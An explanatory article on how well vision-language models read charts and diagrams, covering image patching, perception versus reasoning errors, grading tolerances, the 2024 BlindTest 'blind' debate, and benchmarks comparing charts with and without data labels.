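# How well vision-language models read charts and diagrams

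## What it takes to read a chart, and how a model receives the image

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Users give it photographs, scanned forms and screenshots, and often charts and diagrams. A chart shows data through the position, length, area, angle or colour of marks, which are drawn elements that stand for data, such as bars, points or slices. A diagram shows parts and the relations between them. Examples include flowcharts, circuit diagrams and network diagrams. In a network diagram, edges (lines or arrows) join nodes (dots or boxes).

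Many professional decisions rest on figures of this kind. *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on charts from working practice, gives the examples of an oncologist who weighs treatments using survival curves and an engineer who takes a design wind speed from a contour map. The number these readers need is seldom printed on the figure, so they have to work it out from the drawing. How well models can do this has been disputed since 2024, when several studies reported failures on very simple drawings and one paper called the models "blind". The dispute is hard to settle partly because reading a chart takes several operations, and an error in any of them can produce a wrong answer.

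### A bar chart, step by step

For example, a plain bar chart might show the number of passengers on two ferry lines, North and South, over four seasons. The vertical axis runs from 0 to 100 thousand, with a tick every 20 thousand. Each season has a blue bar and an orange bar side by side, and a legend labels blue as North and orange as South. Someone asks how many more passengers the North line carried in summer than in winter.

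The reader finds the word "summer" under the horizontal axis, sees two bars above it, and uses the legend to identify the blue one as the relevant bar. Looking across from the top of that bar to the vertical axis, the reader finds a point midway between 60 and 80, so the value is about 70. Repeating these steps for winter gives 40. The difference is 30, and the axis title gives the unit, thousands of passengers.

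*Chartist* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a computer simulation of how people's eyes move over a chart, uses nearly the same sequence: search for the text label, find the mark that belongs to it, and read the mark's value. It can repeat any step, because people go back to check. Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *The State of the Art in Visualization Literacy* (2025) support this, since viewers scan repeatedly between the marks, the axes, the legend and the title. The steps a reader needs also depend on the question. To find the North line's busiest season, a reader compares the blue bars and ignores the axis.

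Readers need the words on a chart to interpret it. Tsai, Hahn and Siegler (2026), in *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension*, point out that two graphs can look identical and mean opposite things, for instance when one axis counts correct answers and the other counts mistakes. The same article describes experiments in which participants saw a graph for 15 seconds and then judged from memory whether a second one conveyed the same information. They noticed changes in the shape of the data more than 85% of the time, but American children noticed changed labels or scales only 36% of the time, and American adults and Chinese children and adults did so 54–61% of the time. The survey *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (Yi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists matching text to marks among the main difficulties for models.

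### A network diagram

Suppose the ferry company also publishes a network diagram of its routes, with a node for each port and an edge for each direct crossing, and a passenger wants the trip from one port to another with the fewest changes. The passenger first finds the two ports, then follows an edge from the starting port to the next port, staying on it where other edges cross it. The passenger continues from port to port until a chain of edges reaches the destination, then compares the possible chains by counting their edges.

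Koch, Kurzhals and colleagues (2022), in *Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation*, review experiments in which people mostly located both nodes first and only then looked for the path between them. The drawing itself can make the path harder to trace. Huang (2008), in *An Eye Tracking Study into the Effects of Graph Layout*, gave sixteen people the same path in three drawings. They needed a median of 6.8 seconds with no crossings on the path, 14.7 seconds with near-right-angle crossings, and 29.4 seconds with narrow-angle crossings, but all of them got the path right. Errors came from a habit of first trying edges that head towards the target. In a drawing whose shortest path ran far from the straight line between the two nodes, 15 of the 16 searched the nearer route first and 3 gave a wrong answer.

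A network diagram has no axis and no quantities to estimate, but tracing a path through it requires following every edge correctly. If mistakes were independent, a reader who followed each edge correctly 95% of the time would trace a five-edge path correctly only 77% of the time.

### Perception and reasoning

Two kinds of error can lead to a wrong answer to the ferry question. A perception error is a misreading of what is on the page, such as reading the summer bar as 60 instead of 70 and then correctly subtracting 40 to get 20. Picking the orange bar for the North line is also a perception error. A reasoning error is a wrong step after a correct reading, such as getting 70 and 40 from the chart and then adding them.

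The final answer often doesn't show which of the two happened, because 20 could also come from a subtraction mistake. Researchers therefore look at the steps a model writes out before answering. *PDCR* (2026), a paper on training models with separate rewards for perception and reasoning steps, counts a step as perception if it mainly reads or describes something in the image. Arithmetic and deduction count as reasoning, as does a step that only repeats a visual detail from earlier in the text. Perception and reasoning are not always easy to tell apart in practice. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026), an analysis of models' chart-reading errors, distinguishes direct misreadings, where the model writes 40 for a mark that aligns with 50, from indirect ones, where the model never writes the value but makes a comparison that only a misreading could explain. Both kinds of misreading tend to affect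 later steps, so a long argument that seems logical can rest on one misread bar.

A cleaner method is to ask about each skill separately. *ChartProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) generates such questions from the code that draws each chart, so the right answer is exact. Its perception questions need only the picture (how many bars there are, which is taller), and its simple-reasoning questions ask for one ranking, sum or difference. A third skill, grounding, falls between these two and means tying a label to its mark, such as finding the bar for "summer" and reading its value.

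### How the image reaches the model

A person can look back at a chart's legend as often as needed, but a model without tools for zooming in receives the whole image at once, as a list of vectors (rows of numbers).

The procedure goes back to the Vision Transformer of *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches of side P. A learned linear map then turns the colour values of each patch into one vector. An image of 672 by 672 pixels with 14-pixel patches has 48 patches along each side, or 2,304 in total, and each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values.

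These vectors pass through the vision encoder, a stack of layers in which the vector for one patch takes in information from the others. By the end, the vector for a patch at the top of the summer bar can also reflect what surrounds it. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes an encoder in which most layers exchange information only within windows of 112 by 112 pixels, and four layers connect the entire image. On a chart 672 pixels wide, a bar on the right lies several windows away from the numbers on the axis, so only those four layers can connect the two directly.

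The projection layer then converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can take in. Many models also reduce the number of vectors at this step. The projection layer in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) is a small two-layer network that compresses each block of 2 by 2 neighbouring vectors into one, while the model in the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) averages the four before a similar network processes them. In the example, the 2,304 patches become 24 × 24 = 576 vectors, each covering 28 by 28 pixels. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors take their place in the language model's input just as text vectors do, and the language model draws on both to write its answer.

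The exact sizes differ between models. Among models whose weights anyone can download, Qwen2.5-VL, GLM-4.1V and Kimi-VL produce one vector for every 28 by 28 pixels, and Qwen3-VL produces one for every 32 by 32, according to the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025). *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide to image input for its Claude models, gives one "visual token" per 28 by 28 pixels, or 576 for the example image. OpenAI's *Images and vision* gives a patch size of 32 pixels, which would make 441.

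Developers also cap the total, and they shrink any image above the cap before the model receives it. Claude models from version 4.7 on reduce a 3840 × 2160 image to 2576 × 1449, and older ones reduce it to 1456 × 819. The reduction is larger in the example in OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, where GPT-5.6 at the "high" detail setting receives a 6000 × 6000 image as 2,500 patches, or 1,600 pixels a side. At that size, an axis label 20 pixels tall in the original would be about 5 pixels tall. A model may therefore fail to read a label that is clear on the user's screen.

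### Detail finer than a patch

A model can see details smaller than a patch, so patches are not simply large pixels. Say the ferry chart is 672 pixels square and its axis, from 0 to 100 thousand passengers, is 480 pixels long. Each thousand passengers then takes up 4.8 pixels, and a merged block of 28 pixels spans almost 6 thousand. If a vector recorded only that the bar ends somewhere in its block, the model could not tell 66 thousand from 71 thousand.

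But a vector holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, and these can record where in the block the edge falls. *ResVision* (2026) directly tested this on Qwen3.8, whose vectors each cover 32 by 32 pixels. The experimenters placed 6 to 20 small shapes in a strip ten vectors long, so when there were 20, two shapes had to share each vector. A simple classifier trained on those ten vectors gave the correct count every time.

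*ResVision* also tested pairs of fine striped patterns, with two dark-light cycles per block and the stripes swapped between the two versions. The versions were easy to tell apart right after the patch step, with a cosine distance of 1.42 (0 means the same direction and 2 the opposite), but nearly identical after the full encoder, at 0.07. So hatching or tightly packed lines can blur together even where the position of a larger shape survives. A successful classifier also shows only that the information is present in the vectors, not that the language model uses it.

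### Three ways to a right answer

A model that correctly answers "30 thousand" may have read printed data labels. If "70" and "40" are written above the two blue bars, the task is to read the numbers and match them to the correct bars, without using the axis. If there are no labels, the model may have estimated the values from the marks, as the human reader did. It may also have known or guessed the answer without the picture, because the figures are famous, the wording of the question revealed them, or 30 was one of four options.

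Only estimation shows that a model can read the drawing itself, so a test score means little until one knows which of the three the test measures. Garre and colleagues note that on ChartBench, an earlier benchmark (a standard set of test questions), accuracy fell sharply without data labels. They also excluded from their own test any question that a model could answer from the prompt alone.

Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, went further and gave the bars and categories meaningless invented names, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. On 5,932 questions about exact bar values, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, both small by current standards, answered 97.6% and 97.3% correctly. The charts were easy to read, with an axis that never went above 60, a tick every 5 or 10 and no decoration, but the results show that models can read a value off a bar and an axis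 when the chart is plain enough.

### How graders mark the answers

Any score should be compared with chance level, the score that guessing would earn, which is 25% for questions with four options and 50% for yes-or-no questions. But if 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" scores 70%, so 70% is a better baseline than 50%.

Exact match accepts only the reference answer. It suits names, counts and printed numbers, though someone has to make sure that "seven" and "7" count as the same, a clean-up that *ChartAgent* (2025) carries out before comparing. It does not suit estimates, which nobody can make perfectly. Most chart benchmarks therefore use relaxed accuracy, which accepts a number within a set tolerance of the true value, usually 5%. In the notation of *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026), with y for the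 true value and ŷ for the model's answer, the answer passes if

|y − ŷ| / |y| ≤ 0.05.

(The full formula also guards against division by zero.) For the summer bar at 70 this accepts anything from 66.5 to 73.5.

The rule's tolerance grows with the value, so in the 672-pixel ferry chart a model may misplace the top of the 70 bar by 17 pixels, but would have to place the top of a bar of height 4 to within one pixel. The rule is stricter for differences between bars. A model that reads bars of 70 and 40 as 72 and 39 is within 5% on both, but its answer of 33 for the difference is 10% away from 30 and fails. For dates the rule is far too loose. *EvoChart* (2024) gives the example of 1995 and 2008, which count as equal because 13 years is less than 1% of 2008. EvoChart's own rule allows no tolerance for printed values and 5% for estimated ones, while *ChartQAPro* (2025) keeps the 5% but requires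 years to match exactly. Even for estimates, 5% may be too lax. In a study for *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025), people's readings stayed within 2% of the true value, so its benchmark uses 2%.

No single percentage margin of error suits every figure, so Garre and colleagues have the expert who wrote each question set an acceptable range when the answer must be estimated. A child's growth chart with fine gridlines can be read to within half a centimetre, whereas on a wind-speed map the acceptable range for an answer of 150 mph may be 140–150 mph. A question with several parts counts as correct only if every part is right. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then judges each answer by comparing it with the reference. It never receives the chart, so it cannot substitute its own reading for the expert's. It is also one of the models tested, so it grades its own answers too.

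Network diagrams need a different measure when the task is to list all the connections. Edge F1 combines precision, the share of listed edges that exist, with recall, the share of existing edges that the model lists: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A model that lists 8 edges for a 10-edge diagram, 6 of them correct, has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an edge F1 of 0.67.

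## The claims of 2024 that these models are blind

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) brought the word "blind" into the dispute in July 2024. It tested four leading models on simple tasks with lines, circles and squares. The models averaged 58.07%, while the researchers expected any person to score 100%. The group had started with maps and directed graphs, which are network diagrams whose edges are arrows. Models did poorly on both, so the researchers reduced the images to the simplest form that still caused errors, as co-author Anh Nguyen explains in TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests* (2024). They revised the tests until March 2025, so press reports from 2024 give slightly different scores, such as an average of 58.57%.

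### The seven tasks of BlindTest

The researchers modelled their test set, BlindTest, on the acuity tests that optometrists give. They generated new images by program instead of using real eye charts, because the models already read those charts well and because questions on the Internet can end up in a model's training data. Generating the images also meant that they knew the exact answer to every question.

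The task closest to a chart shows a blue line and a red line on a white background, and the model has to count how many times they cross. Each line runs through three points at fixed horizontal positions and random heights, so it has one bend, and the two lines cross zero, one or two times. In another task, the model has to say whether two filled circles of equal size touch or overlap. The images vary the size of the circles, the direction from one to the other, and the distance between them, from a slight overlap to a wide gap.

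Three tasks ask the model to count closely packed shapes. In the ring task, five to nine circles or pentagons overlap in two rows, like the Olympic logo. The nested-square task shows two to five squares, one inside another, whose edges never meet. The grid task shows a table with 3 to 10 rows and columns, and an answer is correct only if both counts are right. Half of the grids are empty, and the rest have a random word in each cell.

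In the circled-letter task, a red oval surrounds one letter in a string and the model has to name that letter. The strings were "Acknowledgement", "Subdermatoglyphic" and a random run of 20 letters, chosen to test whether knowing the word helped. The last task uses a simplified subway map. Stations A to D are at the middle of the image's four sides, and coloured paths wind between them along an invisible grid of 18 by 18 cells. One to three paths leave each station. The model has to count the single-coloured paths that link two given stations, which takes the same kind of line-following as the ferry map.

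The four models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They were among the strongest available in mid-2024, and newer models have since replaced them. Each model answered two differently worded questions about every image, so misreading one wording could not by itself explain a low score. The researchers also drew the images in several sizes and line thicknesses.

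### What the models got wrong

The models averaged 58.07% across the tasks, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 77.84%. The models averaged 86.70% on the two circles, 56.84% on the line crossings and 48.90% on the subway paths. Guessing on the line crossings would score 33%, so if a model read some images correctly and guessed on the others, an average of 56.84% would mean that it read about 35% of them correctly. The project page for *Vision language models are blind* (2024) gives line-crossing scores of 75% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 67% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 43% for Claude 3 Sonnet and 42% for GPT-4o.

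The score for the two circles looks much better, but the baseline should be higher than the researchers' 50%. In the first version of the test, 10 of the 14 distances left a gap between the circles, so the right answer was usually "no". A model that always answered "no" would have scored about 75% over the two questions. GPT-4o scored 72.7%, and the researchers noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "no" regardless of the distance.

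Most errors came where shapes were close together. The models had trouble with circles that just touched or nearly did, and with lines that ran near each other. When they named the wrong letter in the circled-letter task, it was mostly a neighbour of the right one. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the shapes or letters were much farther apart. The subway maps also became easier when the paths had fewer turns. In the original maps, each path continued straight ahead with a probability of 0.33 at every step. With that probability at 0.9, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 99% of the maps with one path per station.

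Crowding does not explain all the errors. In the paper's first version, all four models counted five overlapping circles correctly every time, but their accuracy fell to near zero with six. When there were more than five circles, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "five" 98.95% of the time. With pentagons it did so only 1.04% of the time, so the researchers concluded that the model was relying on its familiarity with the Olympic logo. Text in the image also affected accuracy. On the project page, the models counted both the rows and columns of an empty grid correctly 34% of the time, and 60% of the time when each cell held a word, although the words don't change the grid's geometry. Tables in real documents nearly always contain text, and the researchers suspected that the models were not used to empty ones.

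Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues found that common prompting techniques did not improve accuracy. They tried giving the models worked examples, asking them to reason step by step, and having a model rewrite the prompt. "Slow-thinking" models, which generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, scored 71.59%, against 72.75% for models that answer directly. This result fits the view that BlindTest measures perception errors, since longer reasoning is of little use to a model that has misread the picture.

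### High scores on charts, low scores on lines

These failures were surprising because the same models did well on chart benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8% on ChartQA, a widely used set of questions about charts, but miscounted the crossings of two bent lines about a quarter of the time. The researchers proposed that models could recognise the overall trend of a line plot but could not "zoom in" on details such as where two lines meet.

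Another reason, Nguyen told TechTalks, is that many benchmark questions don't need the picture. Gemini could answer 42% of the questions in MMMU, a benchmark of college-level problems with images, without seeing any image. That figure isn't for ChartQA, so it shows only that high benchmark scores can have sources other than sight. Models can also get easy points on a chart benchmark by reading the numbers printed on the chart, which they can't do on BlindTest. Two other studies from 2024 measured how much these printed numbers matter.

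### Charts with and without the numbers

*Chat BCG* (Singh, Balian and Martinelli, 2024) tested whether models could read a business slide deck. The study used 31 charts, 15 with the values printed on them, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a data point, pick out the largest or smallest one, or count the points. On the labelled charts, GPT-4o got 16% of 71 questions wrong and Gemini 14%. Both read the pie chart, the simple table and the world map perfectly, but did much worse on slides with several figures. On one slide with two multi-bar charts, GPT-4o got two of five questions right and Gemini one. In other cases GPT-4o read a 3 as an 8, or gave Japan's diabetes rate when the question was about obesity.

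Some of these errors are debatable. One question asked for the "deduction" in a waterfall chart, which shows how a series of gains and losses changes a total. Both models answered −97, but the answer key had 97. With only 71 questions, a few such cases change the error rate by several points.

On the unlabelled charts the error rates were 83% for GPT-4o and 79% for Gemini. These rates overstate how inaccurate the models were, because an estimate counted as wrong unless it exactly matched the researchers' own reading of the chart. The average deviation from the true value, a more informative measure, was 55% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini, though a handful of charts pushed it up. Gemini's answers were off by an average of 226% on a low-resolution stacked bar chart and 6% on a chart with three lines. For the median chart, both models were off by about a third.

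Some of that error comes from picking the wrong mark, or the wrong part of one, rather than from poor estimation. In one case GPT-4o mistook 2015 for 2009 and gave the wrong year's value. On a stacked bar chart, both models gave the height of the whole bar, 50,000, when the question was about a segment worth 35,000. Singh and colleagues estimate human error at under 5% for labelled charts and 10–20% for unlabelled ones, but they did not test any people.

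The two halves of that study used different charts, so some of the gap could come from harder charts. Bendeck and Stasko (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy*, avoided this problem by asking the same questions about the same charts under two conditions. They tested the version of GPT-4 with vision that OpenAI offered in early 2024 on 629 questions about 52 bar and line charts. In one condition the model received the chart and its data table, and in the other only the chart. They ran every question three times and counted it as correct only if all three answers were right, with the usual 5% tolerance for numbers.

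With the data, GPT-4 answered 87% of the questions correctly. Without it, the figure was 31%. The drop was steepest for questions that depend on exact values:

| Type of question | With the data | Chart only |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate a value from others | 96% | 7% |
| Look up a value | 93% | 23% |
| Find the largest or smallest | 87% | 52% |
| Compare values | 84% | 44% |
| Several of these at once | 69% | 37% |

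The model calculated correctly 96% of the time from a table, so most of its errors in the chart-only condition must be perception errors or follow from them. Accuracy fell less for finding the tallest bar because that only takes a rough comparison of heights. GPT-4 read text well, correctly answering all 18 questions about titles and axes.

GPT-4 also had trouble with colour, which the data table did not fix. When a question referred to a segment by its colour, GPT-4 sometimes misread a clear legend, and it made the same mistake in all three runs. The same problem appeared on the VLAT, a 53-question multiple-choice test of how well people read charts. GPT-4 got none of the five questions on stacked bar charts right, and declined to answer four.

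GPT-4 scored 19.67 overall on the VLAT, compared with an average of 28.82 for people. Bendeck and Stasko placed it at around the 16th percentile, which is low, but plenty of people with normal eyesight score lower. The model's strengths were also uneven in a way that people's usually aren't. It identified the trend correctly in 4 of 5 questions, but retrieved a value correctly in only 3 of 13. On a bar chart of countries, it could not read the height of Japan's bar, which people found easy, but it correctly counted the bars shorter than Thailand's, which people found harder.

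Requiring three correct answers to each question lowers the scores compared with benchmarks that use each question once. The VLAT had been public for years, so GPT-4 might have learned the answers in training. To check for this, the researchers wrote similar questions about new charts with invented data, and the results were much the same.

Bendeck and Stasko also gave GPT-4 charts designed to mislead. The model rated the difference between two bars 5 out of 5 when the axis started at 81%, compared with 1 out of 5 when it started at zero. When asked directly whether the chart was misleading, it identified the shortened axis. On a chart with an upside-down vertical axis, it reported an increase as a decrease and did not detect the inversion. These designs mislead people too, so the failures do not distinguish the model from human readers, but they do show that it was responding to the shapes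 on the page.

### Clocks, road maps and flowcharts

Bendeck and Stasko left out network diagrams. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) covered a wider range of drawings in *Multimodal Self-Instruct*, with 11,193 questions about 3,658 images. They had a version of GPT-4 invent scenes, make up data, write code to draw the pictures, and then write questions and answers based on that code. The images included charts, tables, simulated road maps, flowcharts, floor plans, visual puzzles, relation graphs (a kind of network diagram) and "dashboards", meaning dials such as clocks and speedometers.

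| Type of image | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor plans and layouts | 97.6% | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Tables | 95.1% | 84.4% | 88.8% |
| Charts | 93.5% | 67.2% | 61.8% |
| Dashboards | 85.3% | 54.0% | 54.8% |
| Relation graphs | 82.5% | 58.5% | 54.5% |
| Road maps | 75.0% | 59.2% | 37.8% |
| Flowcharts | 65.5% | 49.2% | 54.3% |
| Visual puzzles | 62.5% | 62.4% | 45.4% |
| Average | 82.1% | 64.7% | 60.0% |

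The models came closest to people on tables, where nearly everything is text, and on visual puzzles, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them. They were furthest behind on dials, by about 30 points. Reading a clock requires judging the angles of two hands on a circular scale. In one of the paper's examples, the clock showed 8:10, but GPT-4V, the earlier vision version of GPT-4, read it as 10:10, and Gemini 1.5 Pro read it as 2:42. A follow-up question asked what the time would be after eight hours of work. GPT-4V added the eight hours correctly to get 7:10, but this time it had read the same clock as 11:10.

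The human baseline is the weak part of this study. It averages the scores of two undergraduates, who got only 65.5% on flowcharts even though these are not that hard to read. Some of the answers in the key may be wrong, since a model wrote them and the final versions were chosen by a vote among its repeated answers. Strict grading may also have lowered the human scores, because numbers had to match exactly except on charts, tables and dashboards. Grading was more lenient on road maps, where a model got partial credit for the share of landmarks it named in the right order, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 59.2% does not mean that it gave a fully correct route on 59.2% of the maps.

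Zhang and colleagues also showed that training could remove some of the failures. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, on 62,476 generated examples of charts, tables and road maps. Its score on road maps rose from 0.3% to 67.7%, higher than that of any commercial model they tested, and its score on charts rose from 10.5% to 30.3%. But on flowcharts, which were not part of the training, its score rose only from 9.6% to 12.3%, and on dashboards it did not improve. The model improved mostly on pictures like those in the training set, and the test maps came from the same generator as the training maps.

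The same approach worked less well on BlindTest, where an open model of similar size did not become good at the tasks even after training on them. Whether a model can learn to read a type of drawing may therefore depend on the model and the training data, and neither study covered enough combinations to show which matters more.

### Whether "blind" was the right word

The first version of the BlindTest paper concluded that the models' vision was at best like that of a person with myopia, who sees fine details as blurry, and at worst like "an intelligent person that is blind ...". The same day that the paper began to circulate widely, the programmer Simon Willison objected in a blog post with the same title, *Vision language models are blind* (Willison, 2024). He found the failures interesting and useful to know about, but did not think they justified the conclusion. He compared them to language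 models' failures at counting the letters in a word, which nobody took to mean that the models were useless.

Willison was right to object to the word "blind", because the models must have been using information from the image. Their answers improved when two circles were moved further apart, and they could find the tallest bar without being given any data, name the letter next to the circled one, and tell a rising line from a falling one.

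The phrase "educated guesses" fits some cases better. Gemini answered "five" for any number of rings, and GPT-4o scored slightly lower on the two circles than it would have by always answering "no." Even in these cases, the models may have processed the image and then defaulted to a habitual answer when the picture was hard to make out.

The comparison with myopia fits the effect of spacing better than it fits the results for image size and line width. If the models had merely seen a blurry picture, larger images and thicker lines should have helped, but in the first version of the tests, most models performed about the same across image sizes and line widths.

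The letter-counting comparison is also weak, at least for charts. Few people need a language model to count letters, but reading values from a chart without labels requires it to locate the top of a bar and to tell lines apart where they meet. The errors in BlindTest concerned only simple geometry, but much of chart reading is simple geometry, and the results of Singh and colleagues and of Bendeck and Stasko suggest that the same weakness had practical consequences.

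The BlindTest researchers also changed their explanation. In the summer of 2024 they suspected "late fusion", in which developers build a model from separately trained vision and language parts. Nguyen told TechTalks that the vision part of such a model processes the image before the model has read the question, so it cannot look for what the question is about. By December, in the conference version, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues blamed the way models convert an image into tokens, the units that the language model takes in.

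The final version, from March 2025, kept "blind" in the title but added a subtitle about failing to translate detailed visual features into words. By then the researchers had tested the internal vectors of two small open models and found that they contained the information needed for two of the tasks. This differs from the claim in the title, since a person who sees that two circles overlap and then gives the wrong answer isn't blind. *BLINK* (Fu et al., 2024), a test of general visual perception on which GPT-4V scored 51% and people 96%, had already used a more careful phrase, saying that models "can see but not perceive".

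In August 2025, Modern Descartes' *Multimodal LLMs are blind*, an essay on a software engineering blog, still called newer models blind. Its evidence came from an attempt to use models to extract questions from chemistry exams, which included cropping the drawings of molecules out of the page. When asked to mark the structure of sucrose, Gemini 2.5 Pro drew a box around the printed word "Sucrose". Claude Sonnet 4 correctly named four molecules from their drawings but was wrong about where on the page an image was.

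The essay argued that a model works like a blind person's screen reader, reducing the image to something like a 250-word caption and missing anything the caption leaves out. The author admitted that the analogy was imprecise, since no text caption is ever produced. The analogy does capture the fact that the model extracts its description of the image without knowing the question. But it does not explain one of the author's own observations, that Gemini could accurately transcribe a table of 50 rows and 10 columns of six-digit numbers. The author suspected that Google was supplying the text from a separate character-recognition program, but offered no evidence beyond the result itself. Locating objects on a page is also a different task from reading a chart, so the essay adds little to the evidence on charts.

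Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, saw a newer study as support for the BlindTest paper in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*. Models in that study described images they had never received, and one ranked first on a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays without any image. That is a serious problem for the benchmark and for anybody who relies on such descriptions. But a model that makes up an answer when it has no picture may still read a picture correctly when it has one, and BlindTest only tested models on pictures they had been given.

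## Estimating values from position, length and colour

The questions in BlindTest are only about shapes, such as whether two lines cross. To read a chart without data labels, the reader must also turn the position or size of a mark into a number.

### From pixels to a number

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. If the axis runs from v0 to v1, and its baseline is the point that stands for v0, then

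value = v0 + (pixel distance from the baseline / pixel length of the axis) × (v1 − v0).

If an axis from 0 to 200 is 400 pixels tall, each pixel stands for half a unit, and a bar that rises 120 pixels above the baseline has a value of 60. A 14-pixel patch spans 7 units, so a model that places the top of the bar one patch too high reads 67 instead. This error of nearly 12% exceeds the usual 5% tolerance, which allows only 3 units, or 6 pixels. The error is not inevitable, since a vector can record a position more precisely than to the nearest patch.

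The ends of the axis matter as much as the measurement. If the axis ran from 100 to 200, the same bar would represent 130, so a reader who overlooks where the axis starts gets the wrong value even after measuring the bar perfectly. In practice, people use the two ticks nearest the top of the bar as v0 and v1. If they choose the right pair, their error cannot exceed the gap between the two ticks.

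How a reader estimates a value depends on the visual encoding, which is the property of a mark that represents its value. For a point in a scatter plot, this is position. For a bar that starts at the baseline, the reader can use either its length or the position of its end. A segment in the middle of a stacked bar doesn't start at the baseline, so the reader has to read both ends and subtract, and an error in either reading can make the result wrong. A bubble represents its value by area, which grows with the square of the diameter, so a 5% error in the diameter causes an error of about 10% in the value. A shade of a colour has no distance to measure, so the reader finds the matching shade in the legend and reads the number beside it.

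On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, and the formula becomes

value = v0 × (v1 / v0)^(pixel distance / pixel length).

On a logarithmic axis that runs from 1 to 10,000 over 400 pixels, the value multiplies by 10 every 100 pixels. A mark halfway between 100 and 1,000 represents about 316, but a reader who treats the axis as linear between those two labels gets 550. Reading a mark one 14-pixel patch too high multiplies the estimate by about 1.38, wherever the mark is. The 5% tolerance is also just over 2 pixels everywhere on this axis, whereas on a linear axis it grows with the bar's length.

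### With and without data labels

ChartQA, the best-known chart benchmark, seldom requires estimating values from position, length or colour. *EncQA* (Mukherjee and Ren, 2025) found that a reader could answer 81% of ChartQA's 1,250 human-written test questions from text printed in the image. In *ChartBench* (2023), 76% of test charts have no data labels, and *ChartAgent* notes that these include charts from all nine of ChartBench's categories. Accuracy fell sharply on charts without data labels, but drawing the same data with and without labels is a cleaner test.

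*Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these models read charts. The researchers drew each of 1,000 small datasets, with at most five data points apiece, as 14 kinds of chart. GPT-4o wrote ten kinds of question from the data tables, which made 140,000 questions for each model. It also graded the answers against the tables, with a 5% margin for values, and a manual check found its grading right about 99% of the time. For comparison, 27 college-level crowd workers answered a sample of the questions.

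| Chart | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar, with labels | 98.4% | 85.7% | 85.0% | 52.2% |
| Bar, without | 96.2% | 68.7% | 53.4% | 32.4% |
| Line, with labels | 97.8% | 78.8% | 72.6% | 44.7% |
| Line, without | 95.3% | 55.1% | 42.8% | 26.0% |
| Scatter, with labels | 97.6% | 77.5% | 75.1% | 46.2% |
| Scatter, without | 94.8% | 59.6% | 41.2% | 27.9% |

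Removing the labels lowered people's accuracy by two or three percentage points and GPT-4o's by about 32. GPT-4o's drop depended on the type of question. On bar charts, its accuracy fell from 88.3% to 63.5% for looking up one value, and from 77.6% to 21.0% for calculating something from several values. Bendeck and Stasko saw the same pattern in GPT-4.

The researchers then tested where readings go wrong. They blanked out each of a chart's 144 regions in turn and measured how much this changed the model's scores for the words of its answer. They did this for 100 bar charts, with and without labels, on two open models. Without labels, InternVL2's answers depended on the right regions, such as the correct bar and the axis, in 86 of the 100 charts, yet 34 of those 86 answers were wrong. For the smaller Phi-3.5-Vision, 51 of 80 such answers were wrong. The models had mostly found the right bar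 but failed to line it up with the axis. In one chart, both answered 9,000 when the correct value was 10,337.4.

The two small models that Niu and colleagues traced read very plain bar charts almost perfectly, so this failure is not universal. The gap between their results and GPT-4o's 53% probably comes more from the charts and questions than from the models.

### Reading the axis itself

The formula requires the ends of the axis, and *Plot Twist* (Razeghi, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) asked models for these directly. Its basic questions covered the highest and lowest values in the plot, the approximate ends of the horizontal and vertical axes, and the number of bars. The researchers generated scatter plots of simple functions such as y = 2x, bar charts with one to five bars, and pie charts with the values written on the slices. In April 2024 they put 727 such questions to five models,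 five times each.

Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision answered 52.6% of the questions correctly and GPT-4V 50.0%. Under a more lenient rule, which measures the error against the whole range in question, the scores rose to 73.7% and 68.4%, so many of the misses were fairly small. But even under that rule, Gemini answered every question correctly for only 36.5% of the figures.

Scores varied widely by plot type. Under the lenient rule, both models scored over 87% on pie charts, where they could copy the numbers. Gemini scored 53.2% on bar charts and 37.1% on scatter plots, and GPT-4V scored 42.2% and 40.3%. The end of an axis often has no number, so the reader must extrapolate from the ticks.

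Razeghi and colleagues also asked 218 such questions about 70 real charts from ChartQA. Gemini got 57.9% of them right, compared with 67.4% of the supposedly harder original questions about the same charts. PaLI-3, a 5-billion-parameter Google model, scored 37.7% on the simple questions and 69.7% on the original ones. Most ChartQA questions can be answered by reading text printed on the chart, so the simple questions may well have required more visual measurement than the original ones.

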